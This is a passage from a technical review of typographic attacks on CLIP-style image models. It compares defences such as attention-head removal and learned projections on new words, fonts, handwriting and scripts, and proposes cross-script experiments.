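Gating reduced the loss for ViT-bigG to 0.4 points, and the average loss with clarity-selected heads from 1.0 to 0.2. It also lowered the average accuracy on Disentangling by 5.6 points. Like sparse-feature suppression, gating depends on the picture, but it changes a head's entire output. The researchers tuned $\theta$ for each model on pictures with attacks, so the gated version needs labelled data even if selecting the heads does not.

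### Why one direction for writing fails

A finer version of the defence would leave the head active and ignore only the patches that contain writing. Liu and colleagues tried to find these patches with one direction per head, the average of its directions for written words. This method didn't restore accuracy under attack. Its AUC, the probability that a patch with text scores higher than one without, was between 0.37 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Separate probes for the individual features reached 0.74 to 0.92.

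The average fails because many of the features are selective for particular words. When the researchers wrote 100 different words on pictures, 69% of the text-sensitive features in the last layer of ViT-B/16 had a single word on at least half of their ten most activating pictures. If $n$ words had perpendicular directions of equal length, the cosine between their average and any one of them would be

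$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is only 0.1 for 100 words. Real word directions share letters and are unlikely to be perpendicular, but the example shows how averaging can weaken a signal that separate probes detect easily.

This matters for concept-erasure methods that remove only the average effect of writing, $m$, and leave the word-specific part, $e_t$. The failure inside the heads suggests that $e_t$ is large, but it doesn't show how large $e_t$ is in the final embedding, where no one seems to have run the same test.

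### Removing a source instead of a direction

The visual projection multiplies the whole embedding by $W$, so it treats the contribution of every head alike:

$$Wx = WUs + \sum_{l,h} Wc_{l,h} + \sum_l WUq_l .$$

If a head for textures and a head for letters write along the same direction, a projection has to keep both contributions or remove both. Turning off the letter head removes only its own contribution. The eight heads that Dyslexify removes from ViT-B have 64 dimensions each, so together they could write into as many as 512 dimensions, the size of the whole embedding. A projection that removed every direction they could write along might leave nothing, but removing the heads barely lowers accuracy.

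On food photographs, Dyslexify lowers ViT-B's accuracy by 1.0 point when the pictures are clean and raises it by 22.6 points when they have wrong names written on them. In Azuma and Matsui's test, the visual projection lowered accuracy by 29 points on clean pictures and 13 points on those with wrong names. The two tests used different models, and some of the projection's loss comes from its ImageNet training, so a fair comparison would need a new projection trained for the same OpenCLIP model. But the gap is large enough to suggest that it is easier to separate spelling from appearance by disabling the attention heads that carry spelling than by projecting the finished embedding.

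Removing heads requires access to the network's internals, and anyone with stored embeddings has to run every picture through the changed model again, whereas a projection works on the stored vectors. Head removal also provides no counterpart to the spelling subspace, which is better than CLIP at recognizing written words. The division between heads is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues found one head in ViT-B/16 that responded to all of the word "pot" in one picture but only to part of "cauliflower" in another, while a second head responded to "cauliflower" and missed "pot". They left heads with intermediate scores unclassified and didn't measure how much their method reduces the model's ability to read.

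### Systems that use the patch tokens

Dyslexify changes only what heads write to the class token. Many systems that answer questions about images also pass the patch tokens to a language model, and these still contain the letters. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *ResiDual* found that, among the heads in the last four layers, the letter head in layer 22 had the least similar outputs for the class token and the patches. A head's effect on the class token may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the patches.

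Liu and colleagues tried to extend their method to Gemma-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. They trained new dictionaries on the models' image encoders and set the output of the selected heads to zero for all tokens. They asked the models 3,166 multiple-choice questions at each of three levels of attack. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after zeroing the heads.

| Pictures | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen3-VL 8B | InternVL3.5 8B |
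|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6 → 94.6 | 94.9 → 95.2 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| Easy attack | 49.9 → 52.3 | 74.1 → 75.8 | 63.6 → 63.7 |
| Medium attack | 48.7 → 49.8 | 71.3 → 73.5 | 60.7 → 60.7 |
| Hard attack | 46.1 → 47.5 | 64.5 → 66.1 | 50.3 → 50.2 |

The easy attack lowers Gemma-3's score by about 45 points, and the change recovers only 2.4 of them. In a separate run, a random set of the same number of heads matched the selected heads on the easy and medium attacks and fell behind by 0.9 points on the hard one. The improvement for Qwen3-VL is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about two points.

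InternVL3.5 doesn't benefit. Two training runs also selected largely different heads in its deepest layer, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that its encoder has no small group of heads for written words. Alternatively, the selected heads may respond to writing, but the language model may get the same word from other patch tokens.

*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* makes the stronger claim that reweighting or removing such heads significantly improves question answering under attack. The results for Qwen3-VL show that a statistically significant improvement can still leave most of the damage from the attack in place.

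## New words, fonts, scenes and languages

Most of these methods learned to recognize writing from photographs on which software had drawn English words or random Latin letters. Real streets also contain surnames, logos, neon signs and, in much of the world, other scripts. How well a method works on these depends on whether it has learned about letters in general or only what its training images look like. Researchers have tested the methods thoroughly on new words, partly on new scenes and fonts, and hardly at all on new languages.

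### New words

Materzyńska and colleagues tested their projections on English words kept out of training and on nonsense strings. The spelling projection matched both kinds to typed text far more often than CLIP did. The nonsense strings are the harder test because they have no related words in the training set. Most of the English corpus went into training, so a held-out word such as "walking" would often have related training words like "walk" or "walked". The nonsense strings also contain every letter equally often, whereas English rarely uses "q" or "z", so the projection can't have succeeded by handling only the common letters.

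The English words were all in lower case, and nobody seems to have tested the projections separately on capitals, digits or phrases. Capitals matter because signs often use them. CLIP's text encoder converts typed text to lower case, so "STOP" and "stop" have the same text embedding, and the image encoder has to place images of both near it even though the letters have different shapes. Phrases may be a weak point, since the visual projection did little to block the names of car models, which often have several words.

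Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tested unmodified CLIP with unusual words. When they wrote "beetle", which they say was not in the list of class names, on a picture of an apple, CLIP answered "bee". When they changed "Granny" to "Grannie" in another label, CLIP's answer matched the picture instead of the label. Each result comes from a single image, so the trials show that these responses can occur but not how often.

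### Words cropped from photographs

The best test of reading in real scenes uses IIIT5K, the set of words cropped from photographs. Materzyńska and colleagues embedded each crop and searched for the right word, first among 1,000 candidates and then among all 1,772 different words in the set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Dimensions | 1,000 candidates | 1,772 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
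| CLIP | 512 | 69.43 | 63.00 |
| Spelling projection | 128 | 67.67 | 63.20 |
| Spelling projection, no penalty | 128 | 45.56 | 39.23 |
| Spelling projection | 64 | 64.56 | 61.17 |
| Spelling projection, no penalty | 64 | 44.80 | 39.00 |

With 128 dimensions, the projection recognizes photographed words about as well as CLIP does with 512. Most of the information CLIP uses for this task therefore lies in a quarter of its dimensions, and training on software-drawn letters was enough to find them. But the projection doesn't improve on CLIP here. Its lead of 0.20 points on the longer list is at most ten of IIIT5K's 5,000 pictures, whereas on word images with a white background, the 64-dimensional projection matched real words almost 16 points more often than CLIP.

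The shorter candidate lists may partly explain the missing improvement, since the earlier test had 20,258 candidates. On IIIT5K, when the list grows from 1,000 to 1,772 candidates, CLIP loses 6.4 points and the 64-dimensional projection loses only 3.4, which reduces the projection's deficit from 4.9 points to 1.8. On a list of 20,000 words, the projection might well be ahead again. But two lists are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in more than length.

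The best projection size was 64 dimensions for nonsense strings on a white background, but on IIIT5K 128 dimensions do better by 2 to 3 points. Photographed words vary in colour, lighting and angle, so recognizing them may require directions that clean letters don't. The difference may instead come from the words themselves, since part of CLIP's advantage on real words seems to lie outside the 64-dimensional subspace. Testing the 128-dimensional projection on clean images of real words would help decide between these explanations.

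The orthogonality penalty matters more here than on clean word images. Without it, the spelling projection still beats CLIP on clean images but scores about 24 points below CLIP on IIIT5K. Training without the penalty enlarges directions that evidently work much better for software-drawn letters than for photographed ones.

These scores are hard to compare with those from other papers. Hufe and colleagues also used IIIT5K's list of 1,000 candidates, and their unmodified OpenCLIP ViT-B identified only 29.2% of the words, compared with 69.4% for OpenAI's model in the 2022 test. OpenAI's models may recognize words better, which would fit their greater vulnerability to written labels. Differences in image preparation could also contribute. CLIP's standard procedure crops each picture to a central square, which removes both ends of a long word unless the picture is padded or squeezed first.

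Materzyńska and colleagues report no IIIT5K results for the visual projection. They tested whether CLIP could still name objects photographed with paper notes, which is possible even if much of the word remains in the embedding. Running the visual projection on IIIT5K would measure how much photographed writing it leaves readable. But each word in IIIT5K fills most of its picture, so the dataset can't show whether either projection handles a small sign in a busy street.

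### A text detector that missed real text

Hufe and colleagues give an example of how software-drawn text can mislead. They took the attention head in ViT-B that scored highest for attending to text and measured how much of its attention went to the picture's patches instead of the class token. When they used this measure to distinguish ImageNet-100 pictures with added words from the originals, it ranked a picture with an added word above an original 88.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.887). A linear classifier trained on the same task reached a perfect AUC of 1.0.

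But the linear classifier had not learned to detect writing. Many of the originals already contained text, and the classifier labeled many of these as free of text. The attention head did respond to such text. Its values for the originals formed two groups, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in the pictures in the higher group.

The perfect score was a reason to doubt that the classifier was simply detecting writing. The labels recorded whether software had added a word, so every original counted as "no text", even if it had a watermark across it. To score 1.0, a classifier must rank all these originals below every picture with an added word, which requires it to use something other than the presence of writing. It could use the sharp edges of the added letters, for instance, or their fonts.

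The same labels count against a good text detector. Suppose that a share $p$ of the originals contains writing and that a detector responds to it exactly as it responds to added words. It then does no better than chance on those originals and is always right on the others, so

$$\text{AUC} = (1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}.$$

If 23% of the originals contained writing, a flawless detector would score about 0.887. The actual share is unknown, so the head may make real mistakes. But its lower score isn't evidence that it is worse than the linear classifier at detecting writing.

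This is a particular problem for concept erasure, because the average shift $m$ would include any peculiarities of the added words. LEACE relies most on directions in which ordinary pictures vary little, and those directions could easily respond only to software-drawn letters. LEACE might then leave the embedding of a photograph with a real sign almost unchanged, even though its guarantee held on the training pictures.

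The 2022 projections are less vulnerable to this problem. In the comparisons that train the spelling projection to read, every picture contains software-drawn letters, so recognizing that software drew them doesn't help it find the right string. The visual projection also helped with handwritten notes, so it can't have learned only to ignore signs that software added the text. But it helped much less on two of the three sets of notes, and no one seems to have examined whether the handwriting was part of the reason.

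### Printed fonts and handwriting

Materzyńska and colleagues don't name the training fonts in the paper or on the project page, so it is unclear how far the 2022 projections had to generalize to work on handwriting. The results on IIIT5K and on paper notes are good evidence that the projections transfer to new lettering if the training used one plain font, but they would be less surprising if it used a hundred fonts, including some that imitate handwriting.

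Later papers give more detail about fonts. Azuma and Matsui trained their defence on text in bold, normal and italic, which they call three fonts. Hufe and colleagues used text in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial to choose which attention heads to remove, then tested the altered models on the three sets of photographed notes. The table gives averages over their five models, and the last column shows the share of the original errors that disappeared.

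| Pictures | Lettering | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 with added names | three printed fonts | 20.1 | 42% |
| Disentangling | handwritten notes | 19.4 | 40% |
| PAINT photographs | handwritten notes | 17.8 | 39% |
| RTA-100 | handwritten notes | 13.5 | 30% |

The heads chosen using printed letters evidently encode handwriting too. The smaller gain on RTA-100 may have little to do with lettering, since that dataset also varies in other ways, such as distance.

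A cleaner comparison changes only the lettering. Westerhoff and colleagues built SCAM for this, a set of 1,162 photographs showing 660 kinds of objects next to sticky notes with 206 different words or phrases. Nine people took the photographs, using different phones, so the handwriting varies. The researchers made two edited copies of each photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced it with the same word in the font Roboto, keeping the original ink colour. The model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

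| Model | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten | Roboto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8 | 36.6 | 22.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1 | 40.1 | 26.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5 | 74.7 | 56.2 |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |

SigLIP is a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss. Across all the CLIP-type models, text in Roboto lowered accuracy by 36 points on average, 10 points more than handwritten text did.

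Synthetic attacks are not an exact substitute for real ones, because a printed word is a stronger attack than the same word written by hand. Among models that were at least 90% accurate with the writing covered, handwriting fooled the average model on 359 pictures. Roboto fooled it on 341 of those and on 154 others, probably because CLIP reads print more reliably. A defence can therefore look better on handwritten notes than on printed labels only because handwriting fools the undefended model less often.

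Results with printed text are a poorer guide to which handwritten notes will fool systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. Of the 325 pictures on which handwriting fooled the average such system, printed text in Roboto fooled it on only 201.

Apparently no one has yet used SCAM to test the 2022 projections. It would suit them well, because its three versions of each photograph make it possible to measure separately how much accuracy the visual projection loses on clean pictures and how well it blocks each kind of lettering. However, the loss would look small with only two names to choose between, since telling a clock from a taxi requires much less visual detail than choosing among a thousand classes.

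### Neon, engraving and other styles

ImageNet-100-Text-D, which Liu and colleagues made with an image-editing model, has more varied lettering. In each of 5,000 pictures, the model added a wrong class name beside the object as a neon sign, a comic speech balloon, a street sign, a billboard, an engraved metal plate, three-dimensional lettering or an obvious watermark. The model sometimes misspelled the name.

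Dyslexify chose its heads using plain printed fonts, but it still removed about a third of the errors on these pictures, compared with 42% in the original test with those fonts. The two figures come from different runs with different amounts of data, so the drop may not be due to the lettering.

The Clarity Score offers a stronger test of transfer because it finds heads using ordinary ImageNet pictures without added text. Silencing these heads removed about 42% of the errors. Text features also seem to respond to many kinds of lettering, including product labels, book covers, watermarks, engraved plaques and clock numerals in the examples that Liu and colleagues print. One feature in the image encoder of InternVL3.5 responded to typewriter keys, computer keys, lettering on glass bottles and stamped metal. But the examples show only the four pictures that activate each feature most, and the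 features were chosen from those with high scores for text.

Liu and colleagues don't give results for each style separately, so a method could fail on engraved plates and still have a good average. They list handwriting, extreme warping and very low contrast among the attacks their evaluation doesn't cover. Including handwriting is puzzling, since their three sets of photographed notes are largely handwritten. Perhaps they mean handwriting much less legible than the notes.

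Highly decorative fonts may weaken an attack even without a defence. When Noever and Noever wrote "maze" in increasingly maze-like letters, CLIP eventually stopped recognizing the word and answered "web site". It classified the word "alphabet", written in letters made of spider webs, as a spider web. In another picture, black letters changed CLIP's answer but red ones didn't. These are single examples, but a test of unusual lettering should probably first check whether unmodified CLIP can read it.

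### Other scripts

There appear to be no published tests of either 2022 projection, or of the other defences described here, on Chinese, Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari or accented Latin writing. Noever and Noever list foreign text among their attack types but report no result for it. Westerhoff and colleagues wrote all their notes in English and name this as a limitation. Some of their 99 models were trained on LAION-COCO NLLB, which has captions in many languages. English notes fooled these models too, with average accuracies of 69.0% for the CLIP versions and 75.8% for the SigLIP versions, but this is not evidence about notes in other languages.

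CLIP may read other scripts poorly because of its training data. Radford and colleagues took most of their search queries from the English Wikipedia, and LAION-2B contains only pairs with captions classified as English. An English caption would rarely repeat the characters on a Chinese shop sign, so recognizing them would do little to lower the loss. Accented Latin letters and brand names in Cyrillic may be easier, because they look like letters CLIP can recognize or appear more often in English captions.

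The most relevant indirect evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who used their text attribution score to rank the heads twice, once with real words and once with scrambled letters in the same place. The rankings correlated at 0.978 in ViT-B/16 and 0.794 in ViT-H/14. Scores from scrambled letters predicted slightly better how much removing each head would help against attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score detects the form of script, not whether anyone can read it.

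The higher correlation, in ViT-B/16, is less convincing because a blank or solid border in place of the text predicted the effect of removing a head almost as well as real words did, with a correlation of about 0.55 compared with 0.57. Many of these heads may attend to borders, in which case any two kinds of text would give similar rankings. In ViT-H/14, the heads clearly respond to something that words and scrambled letters have in common. The correlation there was at most 0.175 for areas without text, compared with 0.35 for real words and 0.39 for scrambled letters.

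How well the result predicts what would happen with Arabic or Chinese depends partly on how the researchers scrambled the letters, which the paper doesn't explain. If they only changed the order, every letter was still Latin. If they broke up the letters and rearranged the strokes, the result is better evidence about unfamiliar scripts. Even then, a head that responds to Chinese characters might pass on only the presence of writing, without distinguishing one character from another.

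If the heads do respond to any script, removing them should work better across scripts than the visual projection does. Removing a head discards any information it would have taken from the writing, whereas the projection removes particular directions learned from Latin strings. The writing-like textures in pictures generated through the visual projection loosely fit this idea, but their resemblance to Asian scripts was only an impression and doesn't show whether CLIP can read those scripts.

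FontCLIP, a model published in 2024, transfers knowledge of font attributes, such as how formal a font looks, from one script to another. This transfer isn't evidence that the model can read, since a person who can't read Korean can still tell a formal Korean font from a playful one.

### An experiment that would settle the question

One could train the projections on one of six scripts (unaccented Latin, accented Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic, Devanagari and Chinese) and test them on the other five. The 2022 procedure needs few changes because it only requires strings that one can type and draw. Using OpenAI's ViT-B/32 would allow comparison with the existing matrices, but a multilingual CLIP model should be more likely to read all six scripts.

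The first step is to test whether the unmodified model can read each script. This can be done with the image encoder alone, by drawing a string on a photograph and searching for the word image with the same string. The two pictures should use different fonts, so that matching outlines aren't enough. If pictures were compared with typed text instead, a failure wouldn't show which encoder was at fault, because the text encoder may not handle the script either. Linear probes trained to identify a hundred strings in each script would detect information that the search misses.

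Let $r_0(B)$ be unmodified CLIP's accuracy in this search for script $B$, and let $r_A(B)$ be the accuracy after a visual projection trained on script $A$. The share of the possible removal that carries over from $A$ to $B$ is

$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{r_0(B) - r_A(B)}{r_0(B) - r_B(B)} .$$

$T$ is 1 if training on $A$ removes as much of script $B$ as training on $B$ itself, and 0 if it removes nothing. Suppose CLIP finds the right Cyrillic string in 40% of cases. A projection trained on Latin letters lowers this to 30%, and one trained on Cyrillic lowers it to 2%. Then $T$ is 10/38, or about 0.26, and most of the Cyrillic spelling lies outside the directions that the Latin projection removes. If CLIP finds hardly any strings in a script before projection, $T$ is meaningless because there is almost nothing to remove. Unless accuracy before projection is checked, a low score afterwards could be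 mistaken for successful transfer.

Cyrillic shares many letter shapes with Latin. For example, the Russian word for restaurant, РЕСТОРАН, looks like the Latin string PECTOPAH. A projection trained on Latin capitals might remove it only because of these shared shapes, so one should score strings with shared and unshared letters separately. Chinese strings should be shorter, since two or three characters often make a whole word. To keep the comparison fair, one could choose lengths at which unmodified CLIP finds the strings of each script about equally often.

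The spelling matrices would provide a second measure of whether CLIP uses the same directions for all scripts. If it does, the 64-dimensional subspaces learned from Latin and from Arabic should overlap much more than two random ones, whose expected overlap in a 512-dimensional space is 64/512, or one eighth.

Finally, one could write translated class names on photographs and measure how often CLIP still classifies the object correctly. This needs two controls on the same photographs: a random string in the same script, and plain marks that cover the same pixels. If accuracy fell more with the random string than with the marks, the difference would be an effect of writing in general. If accuracy fell further with the translated name, and the errors shifted towards the class it names, that would mean CLIP had connected the foreign word with its meaning. Repeating all three tests, once with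 the visual projection trained on Latin script and once with the text heads removed, would show which defence still works in another script.
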